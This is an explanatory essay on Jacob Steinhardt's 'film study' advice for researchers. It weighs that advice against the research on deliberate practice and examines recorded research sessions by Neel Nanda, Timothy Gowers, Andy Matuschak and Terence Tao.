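# Jacob Steinhardt's "film study" method for improving as a researcher

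## What Steinhardt's post proposes

"Film Study for Research" is a post by Jacob Steinhardt, a statistics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on machine learning safety. Steinhardt argues that researchers should train their skills as athletes do. He recommends that they study how other researchers think and make decisions, and that they review their own work soon after doing it, with help from other people when they can't get further alone. He wrote the post for his blog, Bounded Regret, and cross-posted it on September 14, 2021 to LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read.

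He was an assistant professor at about that time, according to Imbue's *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, the page for the AI company's podcast interview with him. He had earned his doctorate at Stanford and worked as a research scientist at OpenAI, according to SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025), a conference biography. He is now an associate professor and runs Transluce, an AI research lab he co-founded, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*. Research advice is a sideline for him. Most of his later posts on LessWrong, under the name jsteinhardt, are about AI forecasting and AI risk, though in March 2023 he also wrote one on running productive group meetings.

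### The argument

Steinhardt starts from the claim that research ability, like most skills, can be trained. Researchers spend a lot of time doing research but seldom train for it. Apart from classes and reading, any training they get is a by-product of the work and of contact with a mentor, usually just their PhD advisor or research manager. Steinhardt compares them to basketball players who have somehow made it to the NBA and now hope to keep improving just by playing games.

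The comparison with sport separates performing from training, which are easy to confuse in a job where everyone learns something while working. But research gives slower and less clear feedback than basketball, where every game ends with a score. A project can take a year to fail and leave its author unsure why. A commenter on LessWrong also objected that players all want to win the same game, whereas researchers rarely want to do the same research. The analogy gives a reason to suspect that researchers train too little, but it cannot show that methods from sport will work in research.

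The first habit is film study. Steinhardt notes that high-level athletes watch recordings of games by past greats, current rivals and themselves to pick up ideas from other players and catch flaws in their own play. For researchers, he uses the term to mean studying records of how other researchers think and decide. He considers published papers a poor substitute because they contain the finished product and only the writer's widely defensible thoughts. He looks for the off-the-cuff thinking that comes before that, mainly in blogs, debates, seminar questions, programming streams and histories of science.

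The second habit, which he calls act-reflect-ask, is to do something, consider how it could have gone better, and ask someone else if you cannot work it out. He first describes using it in sport, where he is not an elite athlete himself but learned it from people who are. When a point ends, he thinks about whether anything unexpected happened and whether he wanted to do anything better. He replays those moments in his head, simulating what he would have done differently, until he feels he could make the right decision consistently. If he can't work out the answer, for instance how an opponent got past him, he asks a teammate or, in a friendly game, the opponent. A researcher can go through the same steps after a talk, a seminar or an ordinary week of work.

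Steinhardt gives two reasons why these habits help. The first is that people learn socially and are very good at adopting one another's strategies, so watching and asking are efficient ways to learn. The second is that both habits lead to deliberate practice in real-world contexts. Steinhardt doesn't define deliberate practice, but the term means effortful activity designed to improve a particular skill, with feedback and repetition, as distinct from simply doing the job. The habits fit this definition less closely than he suggests. Replaying a play until the right choice comes reliably involves a target and repetition, and a teammate's answer is a kind of feedback. Reading someone's blog involves none of these unless the reader does something more, such as judging a paper first and then comparing verdicts.

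Researchers who watch others work stand to gain largely tacit knowledge, which is know-how that a person cannot fully put into words and that others pick up by watching and working alongside them. The term came from a commenter who thought it fit the sort of skill Steinhardt had in mind. If much of research skill is tacit, written instructions will miss a good part of it, which is the best reason for wanting something like film.

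Part of this know-how is research taste, the judgment researchers use to choose problems, experiments and next steps when results are slow to arrive. *Two rules for good research taste* traces the phrase back at least to a 2009 note by Dah Ming Chiu, the earliest use found in a quick search. Steinhardt did not use the phrase in the post, but in his reply to the same commenter he ranked understanding earlier work, and having the taste to judge it, among the more important research skills, ahead of programming in most fields.

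Steinhardt also thinks the habits help people other than the one who adopts them. Someone asked for advice has to think about how to improve, and probably improves too. Teams that do this regularly build a culture of growth. He points out that some professional players stay in a league for years, on salaries in the millions, solely because they give such good advice and mentorship.

The post's main empirical claim is that PhD students who take up these habits "often improve quickly as researchers". Steinhardt gives no figures, named cases or comparison with students who did not take them up. He was well placed to notice such a pattern, and it may be real. But students who seek feedback and read widely outside their own project are probably more motivated to begin with, so an advisor's impression cannot show whether the habits helped them or they would have improved quickly anyway.

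### What he advises about recording

Steinhardt proposes that researchers study how other people do research. He does not advise them to film themselves, though the title could suggest it. He says that athletes watch film of themselves as well as of others, and that even the best players benefit from it, but when he turns to research he asks what it would take to watch *other* people. Ideally, he writes, one would observe world experts as they think and run experiments, but much of that work happens inside their heads and nobody routinely films great researchers. The sources he recommends are a way around that problem.

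Giving talks is the only case in which Steinhardt suggests recording oneself. He thinks watching the recording "may be the fastest route to improvement", and he repeats the advice in his summary as a way to learn how to speak. A talk is the part of a researcher's job that most resembles a game. It lasts an hour, it happens in front of people, and video captures most of what matters about it. He also recommends pair programming and watching programmers who stream their work, but neither requires a researcher to record anything.

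Steinhardt also doesn't ask anyone to keep a log of research sessions. The closest thing he proposes is a weekly review, in which researchers recall what felt less efficient than it needed to be, look for improvements, and then ask friends, colleagues or mentors for more ideas. This review relies on memory, whereas film can show athletes mistakes they never noticed. A researcher who follows Steinhardt's advice exactly as written has no equivalent of film for ordinary research work, and so depends on noticing mistakes themselves or on a colleague who was there.

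Several suggestions about recording and watching research work came from commenters on LessWrong, not from Steinhardt. One suggested that PhD students ask their advisors for permission to record their meetings, then review the recordings a month later. The same commenter thought it might help to watch a few videos of how people write papers. Others gave examples of people who had filmed themselves solving problems or taking notes, and one wished that more people would do so.

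### The earlier essay on research as a decision process

Steinhardt had written about research method before, in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018), which discusses the order in which to attempt the parts of a project when several are uncertain and all must succeed. He recommends starting with whatever yields the most information per unit of time. He used to start with the easiest parts, then hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard one and have to scrap the whole plan. Starting with the hardest part is not quite right either, because a part can be hard just because it is long, and a long calculation that will almost certainly work is a poor place to begin.

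He works through an example with two tasks. The easy one takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and the hard one takes 240 minutes and has a 40% chance. Suppose a failure only becomes apparent at the end of a task. Doing the easy task first has a 10% chance of saving the 240 minutes the hard task would take, or 24 minutes on average. Doing the hard task first has a 60% chance of saving 30 minutes, or 18 minutes on average, so the easy task should go first.

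If a failure can instead come to light at any moment, at a constant rate λ, a task of length T succeeds with probability p = e^(−λT), so λ = ln(1/p)/T. The rate is about 0.21 failures an hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one. Because it is better to find failures early, the hard task now narrowly goes first. Steinhardt thinks both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong and admits that nobody can estimate such probabilities well.

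Steinhardt argues that researchers gain more from running quick tests of whether each part is feasible before carrying any of them out. Someone who plans to build a large dataset and train a model on it can first download a few thousand examples and look at them. He also thinks of a project as a branching search. Three steps with ten options each give 1,000 combinations, too many to try, so a researcher needs to rule out whole approaches at once. So whenever something fails, Steinhardt asks why. He recalls spending months on a series of attempts that were all failing for the same reason, which he could have seen from the data he had after a couple of weeks.

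This is close to the "reflect" step of act-reflect-ask, but the aim differs. In 2018 Steinhardt asked why an attempt had failed in order to decide what to try next on the same project, while in 2021 he wanted the answer to change how the researcher would think on later projects. Other people are also central to the 2021 post, but the 2018 essay hardly mentions them.

The essay includes some advice about keeping records, which is perhaps one source of confusion about the later post. Steinhardt tells readers to estimate how long each task will take and then write down the actual time in a daily log. With practice, his own estimates were off by about 30% on average, with some much larger misses, and he thinks others can improve within a few weeks. The log covers only completion times, not how the work went. Still, it trains one narrow skill many times a week with numerical feedback, and in that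 respect it is closer to deliberate practice than most of what he recommends in "Film Study for Research".

In the essay, he again draws on his own experience as evidence. He reports that he made little progress for more than a year before adopting the approach, then finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes also contributed.

### Cowen's question about scales

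Other writers had noticed the same gap between athletes and people who work with ideas. In July 2019, the economist Tyler Cowen quoted the writer David Perell in a Marginal Revolution post, *Learn like an athlete, knowledge workers should train*. Perell, like Steinhardt, uses an example from the NBA. LeBron James made 42% of his shots from the field in his first season and 54% in his fourteenth. Perell credits James's training, although he is guessing when he says that James built his early off-season work around his weak jump shot. Perell concedes that success in intellectual life is harder to measure. Cowen added that he had taken to asking people what they do to train "that is comparable to a pianist practicing scales". He later described it as a question for job candidates too, because employers can learn from the answer how a person thinks about getting better.

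A few days after the first post, Cowen gave his own answer at readers' request in Marginal Revolution's *How I practice at what I do* (2019). He writes every day and spends much of that time setting out views he does not hold. He seeks out clever people who will disagree with him. After a talk or a podcast, he goes back over his weaker answers and thinks through what he should have said, almost as Steinhardt does after losing a point. Cowen does not watch recordings of himself because he fears becoming too self-conscious, but he thinks doing so is probably a good idea for many people.

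Steinhardt doesn't mention Cowen or Perell, and the similarity isn't evidence that he had read them, since the comparison with athletes and musicians is easy to arrive at. Andy Matuschak, who designs tools for learning, also makes it in *Implicit practice*, observing that athletes, musicians and dancers watch tape of themselves and still drill basic skills decades into their careers. He writes that the best scientists and engineers he knows work just as hard but relate to their skills quite differently. All of these writers rely on examples of people they know or have read about, and none of them measured how much researchers train.

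Cowen and Steinhardt also have different kinds of training in mind. Scales are drills that a pianist repeats apart from any piece of music to strengthen one skill. Nearly all the training in Steinhardt's post uses real research, either one's own or someone else's, and he considers that an advantage. A researcher who adopted both of his habits might still have no good answer to Cowen's question.

Cowen takes it as long established that practice improves writing and memory, and extrapolates that it can surely do much more than that for thinking. He also points to athletics and chess, where better training has raised standards, in many cases recently. Steinhardt's argument depends on a similar extrapolation from sport to research, and he cites no studies of practice to support it.

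## Whether practice of this kind improves performance

Steinhardt's premise is that training improves a skill in ways that just using it does not. The main evidence comes from research on deliberate practice, a term the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson introduced in 1993 with Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer. Most of that research is on musicians, athletes, chess players and students.

Training can make a person much better at a task, and nobody in the field disputes this. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) describes an early experiment in which a college student practised memorising random digits for more than 200 hours and went from recalling 7 to recalling 79. Researchers disagree about how far practice explains why some people end up better than others, and most of the well-known figures about practice measure only that.

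### The Berlin violinists

Ericsson and his colleagues studied 30 student violinists at the Music Academy of West Berlin. Professors nominated students who might become international soloists, and ten of these formed the "best" group. Ten "good" violinists came from the same department, and another ten came from the music education department, which had lower admission standards. The researchers asked each student how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since taking up the violin, then calculated the total hours. Macnamara and Maitra (2019) report in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* that by age 18 the best group had averaged 7,410 hours, the good group 5,301 and the music education group 3,420.

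The students also kept a diary for a week. They recorded less practice than they had estimated, but all three groups overestimated to a similar degree. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, report a correlation of 0.74 between estimates and diaries, but they think people recall their practice from 15 or 20 years earlier much less accurately.

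The 1993 paper concluded that differences in practice largely account for differences in performance, even among elite performers. Malcolm Gladwell later popularised the finding as the "10,000-hour rule". Ericsson and Harwell reject the rule because the research did not identify a threshold number of hours and Gladwell counted any time spent on an activity, including public performances and work.

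Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, defines deliberate practice narrowly, using five criteria. The learner has a well-defined task with a clear goal, can do it alone, gets immediate feedback that they can act on, and can repeat the same task or a similar one. The fifth criterion is that a teacher designs the task for that learner and guides them through it. Ericsson calls practice that meets the first four criteria without a teacher "purposeful practice". Merely taking part in an activity is "naive practice", which for professionals means doing the job. In these terms, Steinhardt complains that researchers get little except naive practice.

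Ericsson similarly wrote in a handbook chapter that routine work may not improve people's performance further unless they deliberately try to change particular aspects of it. A study of pianists that Ericsson and Harwell describe gives this some support. The older experts had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours, against 17,927 for the young experts. Those who still practised 10 to 15 hours a week could match the young experts but did not outperform them. Ericsson and Harwell think much of the older pianists' practice after music school only maintained what they could already do. Ageing may also have cancelled out some real gains, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra hours taught them nothing.

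### How much of the difference practice explains

Macnamara et al. (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined 88 studies of 11,135 people to measure how strongly accumulated practice correlated with performance. Practice explained 12% of the variance in performance overall. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2018) corrected the analysis in *Corrigendum*, which raised the overall figure to 14% and slightly changed the figures for each field.

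| Field | Effect sizes (2014) | People (2014) | Variance explained, 2014 | Variance explained, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 1,291 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 1,259 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 2,633 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 5,631 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | 321 | under 1% | 1% |

The variance explained is the square of the correlation. Among 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club, practice correlated with chess rating at 0.42, so it explained about 18% of the variance in ratings. The other 82% reflects other differences between the players and errors in measuring practice and skill. Players reported taking from 3,016 to 23,608 hours to reach master level.

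The 18% describes differences between players, not the share of a player's skill that comes from practice or how much better a player will get by practising. Suppose everyone in a class practises for 1,000 hours and improves enormously. Practice then explains none of the differences between them, even though none of them would be any good without it. If slower learners practised more to keep up, the correlation between practice and skill could even be negative. Hambrick and Macnamara (2019), in *More confusion about deliberate practice*, accept that deliberate practice improves people's performance, but argue that people vary widely in how much of it they need to reach a given level.

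So the 1% for professions doesn't show that professionals gain nothing from practice. It also comes from only seven effect sizes, which cover computer programmers, military pilots, soccer referees and insurance sellers, but no researchers. Macnamara et al. suggest that deliberate practice may be less well defined in professional work, or that people in some of the studies began with different amounts of expertise.

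The results also depended on how researchers measured practice. In the 2014 analysis, practice explained 20% of the variance in performance when people recalled their hours in an interview, as the Berlin violinists did, but only 5% when they or a computer logged the hours as they went along. Logs should be more accurate, so faulty memory may have inflated some of the higher figures.

### The dispute over what counts as practice

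Ericsson objected that the meta-analysis had counted many activities that were not deliberate practice, such as attending lectures, flying aeroplanes, training with a soccer team and watching sport on television. Ericsson and Harwell reanalysed the same studies, keeping only results where performance was reproducibly superior, the practice aimed to improve that performance, and people had practised alone or with individual supervision. Across the 14 of 157 effect sizes that met all three conditions, practice explained 29% of the variance in performance, about twice the earlier figure.

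Ericsson and Harwell then corrected for measurement error, which weakens correlations, and arrived at 61%. This figure depends heavily on the assumed reliability of people's estimates of their own practice. They assume a reliability of 0.6 for the estimates and 0.8 for performance, and 0.29 divided by (0.6 × 0.8) is about 0.6. Macnamara et al. used 0.8 for both when they illustrated the same kind of correction, which would raise Ericsson and Harwell's 29% to only about 46%.

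Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson kept changing the standard. In an earlier response he had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several of his own that he had previously cited as evidence for deliberate practice. He had also sometimes written that performers could design the practice themselves and at other times that a teacher must design it. Ericsson maintains that his definition never changed and that his critics misread it. The critics have the better case on consistency, but Ericsson is right that an hour in a lecture should not count the same as an hour spent correcting a particular mistake.

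For researchers the stricter analysis is no more help than the original, because not one study of a profession met its conditions.

Macnamara and Maitra repeated the violin study in Cleveland with 39 students in three groups of 13. This time the interviewers did not know each student's group, and the students did not know the study's purpose. By age 18 the best violinists had practised an average of 8,224 hours, the good ones 9,844 and the less accomplished ones 4,558. The gap between the top two groups could be due to chance, but most of the best violinists had practised less than the good group's average. Practice explained 26% of the variance, compared with 48% in Berlin, although the Berlin figure combines the top two groups and compares them with the third. The samples are small, and the Cleveland students had entered many more competitions, so practice may separate people less at their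 level. Even so, the result counts against the idea that hours of practice determine who reaches the top.

### Which criteria Steinhardt's habits meet

The 1993 paper explicitly distinguished deliberate practice from observing others, play and paid work, so film study on its own does not count as deliberate practice. In one study of athletes that Ericsson and Harwell discuss, state-level competitors had spent nearly twice as many hours as international competitors watching their sport on television, but only an eighth as many in individual coaching. Most of that viewing was presumably for entertainment, so the study is a poor test of watching film to learn. But it does suggest that watching does little by itself to improve performance.

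Film study might still prepare people for deliberate practice. Ericsson and Harwell argue that violinists must be able to imagine the sound they want before they can hear how their own playing falls short. Similarly, doctoral students who have never watched an expert abandon a weak idea may not know what it looks like to do this well. Watching an expert could show them, but they would still have to make such decisions themselves and find out how good they were.

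Act-reflect-ask comes closer to meeting the five criteria. Suppose a researcher watches a recording of their talk, notices that they explained the main graph too late, reworks that part and gives it again to a colleague. They have a clear goal, do the task themselves, get feedback and repeat the task. If an experienced mentor chose the exercise, it would meet all five criteria. The weekly review fits them less well. A researcher may identify a bad decision about which experiment to run, but they might not face a similar decision for months, and the review doesn't require them to rehearse one.

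Reflection also works only if people can recognise their mistakes. Ericsson and Harwell cite video recordings of children aged 7 to 9 practising music alone. The children did not notice their errors, played each piece through a few times and barely improved. Experienced adults should do better, but a junior researcher can easily misjudge why a project failed. That is a good reason to follow Steinhardt's advice to ask someone.

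Most researchers have no coach to set them exercises, so it matters whether Ericsson's fifth criterion is essential. The evidence suggests it may not be. In the Cleveland study, practice designed by a teacher explained 23% of the variance in performance, slightly less than the 26% for all solitary practice. Ericsson and Harwell found similar correlations with performance for practice with a teacher's guidance (0.56) and without it (0.51). But the Cleveland students all had violin teachers, who had presumably shaped how they practised by themselves. Someone teaching themselves to do research could have far less guidance.

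### Why research is a hard case

Research gives slow feedback and few chances for the repetition that deliberate practice needs. A doctoral student usually chooses a thesis topic only once, while a baseball batter who sees perhaps a dozen pitches in a game can hit several hundred in a practice session of the same length.

The feedback is also noisy, because good ideas often fail and mediocre ones sometimes work. If one researcher's projects succeed half the time and another's succeed 30% of the time, the second has about a 40% chance of doing at least as well as the first over four projects each. Either could easily draw the wrong lesson from their own record.

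Macnamara et al. found that practice explained less of the variance in performance in less predictable activities. The 2014 figures were 24% for highly predictable activities such as running, 12% for moderately predictable ones such as fencing and 4% for unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. They rated predictability by how much the situation can change while someone is acting and by how many actions are possible. Research allows very many actions, which would put it towards the unpredictable end, but a research problem does not change from second to second, so the comparison with an emergency is loose. These figures also describe differences between people, not how much each person gains from practice.

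Practice under a teacher is not enough if nobody knows which methods work. Ericsson gives the example of tarot reading, where students who work hard under an experienced teacher are still very unlikely to get better at predicting their clients' futures. Music teachers can draw on centuries of experience with training methods, but nobody has tested advice about choosing research problems nearly as much, and successful researchers may not know how much of their success came from judgment rather than luck.

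One answer is to divide research into smaller skills. In *Practicing AI research*, Jason Wei describes research as a skill learned through practice, "much like sports or music", and splits it into choosing ideas, designing and running experiments, writing papers and maximising a paper's impact. This division could clearly give faster feedback on some of the skills, though Wei does not argue that it does. For example, a colleague can say within minutes whether an abstract makes sense. Wei shows experimental results to colleagues and asks what is missing, and meets people inside and outside a project to discuss how to frame the paper.

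Choosing ideas is harder to practise this way, and Wei thinks most people would benefit greatly from spending more time on it. A mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour, but the researcher then learns only the mentor's opinion, not whether the ideas work. Fast feedback can also lead researchers to pursue the wrong goal. Wei at first tried to get as many conference papers accepted as possible, and blames this for some incremental work in 2021.

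### Practising research or doing it

Another answer is that the best training for research is research itself. Some evidence from music supports this, since practicing one skill does not necessarily improve a closely related one. Ericsson and Harwell cite a study of 16 pianists in which hours of solo practice did not reliably predict how well they played unfamiliar music at sight (a correlation of 0.32), but hours spent accompanying other musicians, which regularly involves sight-reading, did (0.63). Similarly, solving coding puzzles may mostly improve a researcher's skill at such puzzles rather than at research.

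Doing research is probably excellent training for beginners, because nearly all of it is new to them. It is probably less useful as training for people who have settled into a way of working that is good enough. Their aim is to answer the research question, so they have little reason to keep working on a skill once they have the answer. Separate practice seems most worthwhile for them, although it takes time away from research. A researcher who is constantly interrupted or who procrastinates might benefit more from fixing that than from any amount of practice.

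Steinhardt's habits largely avoid the choice between practice and research, because they use real research as the material. A researcher who spends ten minutes going over a talk loses little time even if it doesn't help much. Studying other people's work can take much longer, so what it replaces matters more.

### The selection problem

People choose how much to practise, which makes it hard to tell what practice does for them. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, whom Macnamara et al. quote, argued that how much people practise may partly reflect their ability, because "we stop doing what we do not do well". A talented violinist gets more praise and wins more competitions, which gives them more reason to keep practising, so their long hours are partly a result of playing well.

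The same doubt applies to the PhD students whose quick improvement Steinhardt reports. Besides motivation, their improvement could also come from having generous advisors, who make it easier to ask for criticism and give better help with everything else. Comparing students before and after they adopt the habits doesn't show whether the habits helped, because most PhD students get better over time.

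Motivation may also affect how well practice works. Ericsson and Harwell cite a study in which practice correlated with children's musical performance only among those who said they wanted to master their instrument. If researchers are similar, the habits could help students who choose them but do little for those whose advisors impose them.

A fair test would recruit students willing to try the habits, randomly assign half to start now and the rest later, and have judges compare their work without knowing who is in which group. The meta-analysis cannot replace such a test because Macnamara et al. excluded experiments that compared trained and untrained people.

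## Studying how other researchers think and work

A recording of a basketball game shows most of what the players decided, but a recording of a researcher would mostly show someone typing or staring at a whiteboard. PhD students come closest to seeing an expert think when they work with their advisor, and Steinhardt thinks people underrate how useful it is for students to build a good model of how their advisor thinks. But an advisor is only one example of an expert, and can take on only a few students.

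Papers are widely available but leave out most of the research process. In 1951 James Watson and Francis Crick built a model of DNA with three chains and the phosphates on the inside, and Rosalind Franklin quickly saw that it was wrong. Their 1953 paper on the structure of DNA criticises a similar three-chain model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey but does not mention the one Watson and Crick had built. Its readers learn the structure but not how Watson and Crick recovered from a bad mistake. Nintil's essay *scaling tacit knowledge* distinguishes learning the content of a field, which is what papers are mainly good for, from learning its social context or learning to do research in it.

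### Steinhardt's substitutes for film

Steinhardt's main substitute is the academic blog. People often send the statistician Andrew Gelman a paper, and he posts his immediate reactions, including what convinced him and which parts seem sketchy. Steinhardt thinks he probably learned more from these posts than from statistics classes, although he says he took embarrassingly few. He also recommends Scott Aaronson's blog for theoretical computer science, and the blogs of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He would start with the earlier posts, though not the very earliest, because once writers have a large audience they feel they have to be more professional and share fewer half-formed thoughts.

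He likes debates for the same reason, as long as the participants haven't overprepared and care more about making good arguments than scoring points. The best he has seen took place largely on blogs, such as the one about whether treating children for intestinal worms is as valuable as its supporters believe. Seminars mostly teach people how to give talks, but the questions afterwards can show how researchers think if the askers have strong opinions and explain them clearly enough to reveal their reasoning.

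Programming streams and pair programming let an observer watch someone work, including which error message they read first and what they try next. Blogs and debates instead show what someone thinks of existing work.

None of this helps much with decisions that take years to play out, such as which direction to pursue. For those, Steinhardt reads histories of science that follow individuals closely and include their dead ends. His examples are *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Richard Rhodes's account of nuclear physics up to and including the Manhattan Project, and *The Eighth Day of Creation*, Horace Freeland Judson's history of molecular biology. One dead end in nuclear physics came in 1934, when Enrico Fermi's group bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought it had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken apart, but almost nobody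 followed this up, and physicists did not recognise fission until the winter of 1938–39.

A reader can cover decades of such decisions in a few weeks. But historians write about people who made important discoveries, so readers see the dead ends of researchers who eventually succeeded and seldom read about those who made equally sensible bets and got nowhere. These books may therefore make persistence seem to pay off more often than it does.

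Steinhardt also mentions Richard Hamming's talk "You and Your Research" and the case studies that law and business schools use, which provide information that would otherwise be hard to gather.

### A dispute over which skill blogs teach

A commenter on LessWrong thought that Steinhardt had confused the skill of understanding and judging research with that of doing the research that goes into a paper. Blogs such as Aaronson's are valuable, but they mainly show the first skill. The commenter considered programming streams a better equivalent of film, and for research had found nothing much better than spending time with experts and watching them work. This scales slightly better than having an advisor, since it doesn't require as close a relationship. The commenter also suggested well-researched biographies.

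The commenter accepted Steinhardt's reply that judging earlier work is an important research skill, but said that many people understand the literature well and still cannot produce interesting new research. They argued that understanding comes fairly naturally to anyone who reads a lot of papers, that developing an idea, testing it and adapting to feedback are harder to learn, and that blogs don't help with those skills.

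They also disagreed about the comparison with sport. The commenter argued that researchers are not all playing the same game, so they have to adapt whatever they borrow and check what gets lost, especially in a new field such as AI alignment. The commenter preferred to compare them to Bruce Lee, who studied other martial arts for techniques he could use in his own. Steinhardt agreed that these differences make learning from others harder, but argued that new ideas often come from people who have also mastered the standard skills. He gave the basketball players James Harden and Nikola Jokić as examples of innovators who, he was fairly sure, study a lot of film. He added that people can get better at having ideas by studying how others come up with them. The commenter had no use for that, already having more promising ideas than time to explore them, and struggled to think of any standard skills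 that carry over directly between fields, since even doing experiments means something very different from one field to the next.

The commenter is right about what blogs leave out. Gelman's readers see him judge finished papers, whereas a researcher in the middle of a project has to judge an idea before there are any results. But the two skills overlap more than the commenter suggests. Someone who has seen Gelman reject many papers for the same weakness may notice it in their own plan before spending three months on it. Blogs seem more useful for learning when to distrust a result than for learning what to do after an experiment fails.

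### Neel Nanda's recorded experiment

The closest thing to film of AI safety research is a series of recordings by Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how AI models compute their answers internally. *Real-Time Research Recording* (Nanda, 2022) is a video of him working on a small problem, published with his code.

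Nanda wanted to know whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could work out the order of its input on its own. A transformer processes its tokens, the pieces of text it reads, in parallel, so developers normally add information about each token's position. Nanda left this out and trained a very small model to output the previous token, a task that requires the order. A model with two layers reconstructed the positions. A commenter guessed that this depends on the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier ones, and Nanda agreed that without the mask everything is symmetric. With it, the tenth token can draw on ten tokens and the first on only one, which gives the model a clue about position.

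Nanda wanted to show research "warts and all", including how long things take, how often they go wrong and what being confused looks like. He spends about 15 minutes of the video on the loss, a measure of the model's errors, which kept spiking during training. A viewer later suggested that the cause was a mistake in the code for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. A common precaution is to raise the learning rate gradually over, say, the first 100 steps and then hold it steady. The code for this multiplies the rate by min(1, step/100), the smaller of the two numbers. The viewer was fairly sure that Nanda had written max instead of min.

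| Training step | Intended multiplier, min(1, step/100) | Multiplier with the bug, max(1, step/100) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

With the bug, training behaves well for a while and then fails as the steps become too large. The bug is hard to diagnose because nothing in the code changes when the failure begins. A paper would normally omit this episode. A viewer can pause the video at the first spike, list the possible causes and see which ones Nanda checks. Publishing the video also got him a free review of his code.

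Logan Riggs said that five people had watched the video together, had fun pausing it to predict what would come next, and wanted a second part. Garrett Baker recognised that his own experiments had lacked a theory of how the network worked. He had been multiplying weights together and plotting the results, and without a theory he had no idea what to do with an interesting picture. Nanda agreed that it helps to form and test hypotheses, but said that exploring first with a standard set of tools is also valid, though harder. Baker's only criticism was that Nanda hadn't explained the code that Copilot, an AI programming assistant, filled in for him.

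Baker's comment is the best evidence that watching a researcher can teach something a paper would not, because he describes a specific mistake and how the video helped him notice it. But he wrote it soon after watching, so it doesn't show whether his later experiments improved. The comments may also be unrepresentative, since viewers who learned nothing had little reason to leave one.

The video also shows tidier research than usual. Nanda chose a small, self-contained question because it would suit a recording, and says he would not have published the result if it had been too much of a mess. Viewers see him make dozens of small decisions, but they don't see him decide what to work on for the next year. Another commenter pointed out that a paper from earlier in 2022 had already found the same effect across different architectures and datasets. Nanda hadn't seen it before making the video,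 though this mattered little for a demonstration.

### Other recordings

Nanda also recorded himself reading through *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a long and difficult paper he had co-written at Anthropic, the AI company. He talked for three hours about which parts he thought were underrated, confusing or a waste of time. One viewer who had previously struggled to read the paper felt they understood its overall results after watching. Learning which parts of the mathematics they could skip helped them most. Nanda made the recording in one take with no preparation, on an evening when he was too tired for much else, so this kind of film takes an expert very little effort.

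In 2021, Anthropic researchers had already released informal videos about the same line of work. On Transformer Circuits' *Transformer Circuit Videos* page, they ask viewers to treat the videos like talks about early results at a group meeting and warn that the thinking is very rough. The paper later superseded the first couple of videos. A student can compare the early videos, the finished paper and one co-author's frank comments on it, an unusually complete record for a piece of research.

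The mathematician and Fields medalist Timothy Gowers has recorded himself solving problems in real time, including six videos of about an hour each on a single geometry problem. A commenter on Steinhardt's post said Gowers seems to choose quite accessible problems, and thought watching him was most like watching an expert athlete do a drill.

Andy Matuschak, who designs learning tools, streamed himself writing notes about a book he disagreed with. In the forum post *Watch Andy Matuschak write notes*, one viewer noticed how often he started writing something, abandoned it and later picked it up again. In *Could streaming help convey tacit knowledge?*, Matuschak expresses doubts about the format. He reports that he felt obliged to narrate and couldn't ruminate while doing so. When he got stuck, he felt pressure to give up or change strategy much sooner than usual, although he has often solved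 problems by persisting for hours or weeks. Because thinking aloud changes how an expert thinks, a stream may teach viewers to move on too quickly.

In a more recent recording, Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, works with an AI agent. The video, from March 2026 and shared by helloplanets (2026) in *Terence Tao*, shows him using Anthropic's Claude Code to translate a proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. According to a viewer in the same discussion, Tao first told the agent to do the whole task, which ran for 45 minutes, crashed the machine and produced nothing. He then broke the task into steps. The viewer found this more interesting than the AI itself, and liked that Tao was open about his failed attempts. As agents do more of the detailed work, recordings like this will show more of how people divide up a problem and less of how they carry out each part. Researchers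 will need to explain what the agent did, or viewers will have Baker's complaint about Copilot on a larger scale.

Such recordings are still rare. *The Best Tacit Knowledge Videos on Every Subject*, a list LessWrong readers helped compile, had only four entries under "Research" in spring 2024: Nanda, Matuschak, a mostly paywalled journal of laboratory methods, and a live-streamer preparing for political debates.

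### How much people learn by watching

Matuschak wonders whether the people who say they learned from his streams are deluding themselves. He has some reason to worry. In experiments by Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien (2018), people who watched a video of a dart throw 20 times expected higher scores than people who watched it once, but scored no higher. Throwing darts depends on physical control, which a viewer can't learn by watching, so the result may apply less to choosing an experiment. But the false confidence could easily carry over, and a researcher takes much longer than a darts player to discover a mistake.

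Studying someone else's solution can work well when the learner then has to use it. John Sweller and Graham Cooper (1985) had school students learn algebra either by solving problems or by alternating between worked examples and problems. Those who studied examples learned faster and made fewer errors on similar problems, but did no better on problems of a different kind. Later experiments found that the advantage shrinks as learners become more skilled, and can reverse. So film study should help a new PhD student more than an experienced researcher, and should help most with tasks that closely resemble the ones studied. This supports the commenter who worried about borrowing from people doing different research.

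How people watch also matters. Michelene Chi and colleagues (1989) asked physics students to talk aloud as they studied worked examples. The students who later solved more problems had more often explained the steps to themselves and noticed when they didn't understand. In later experiments, prompting people to explain the material to themselves also improved learning, which suggests the first result wasn't only due to those students being better. Riggs's group did something similar when it paused Nanda's video to make predictions, which is probably a much better use of the time than watching straight through.

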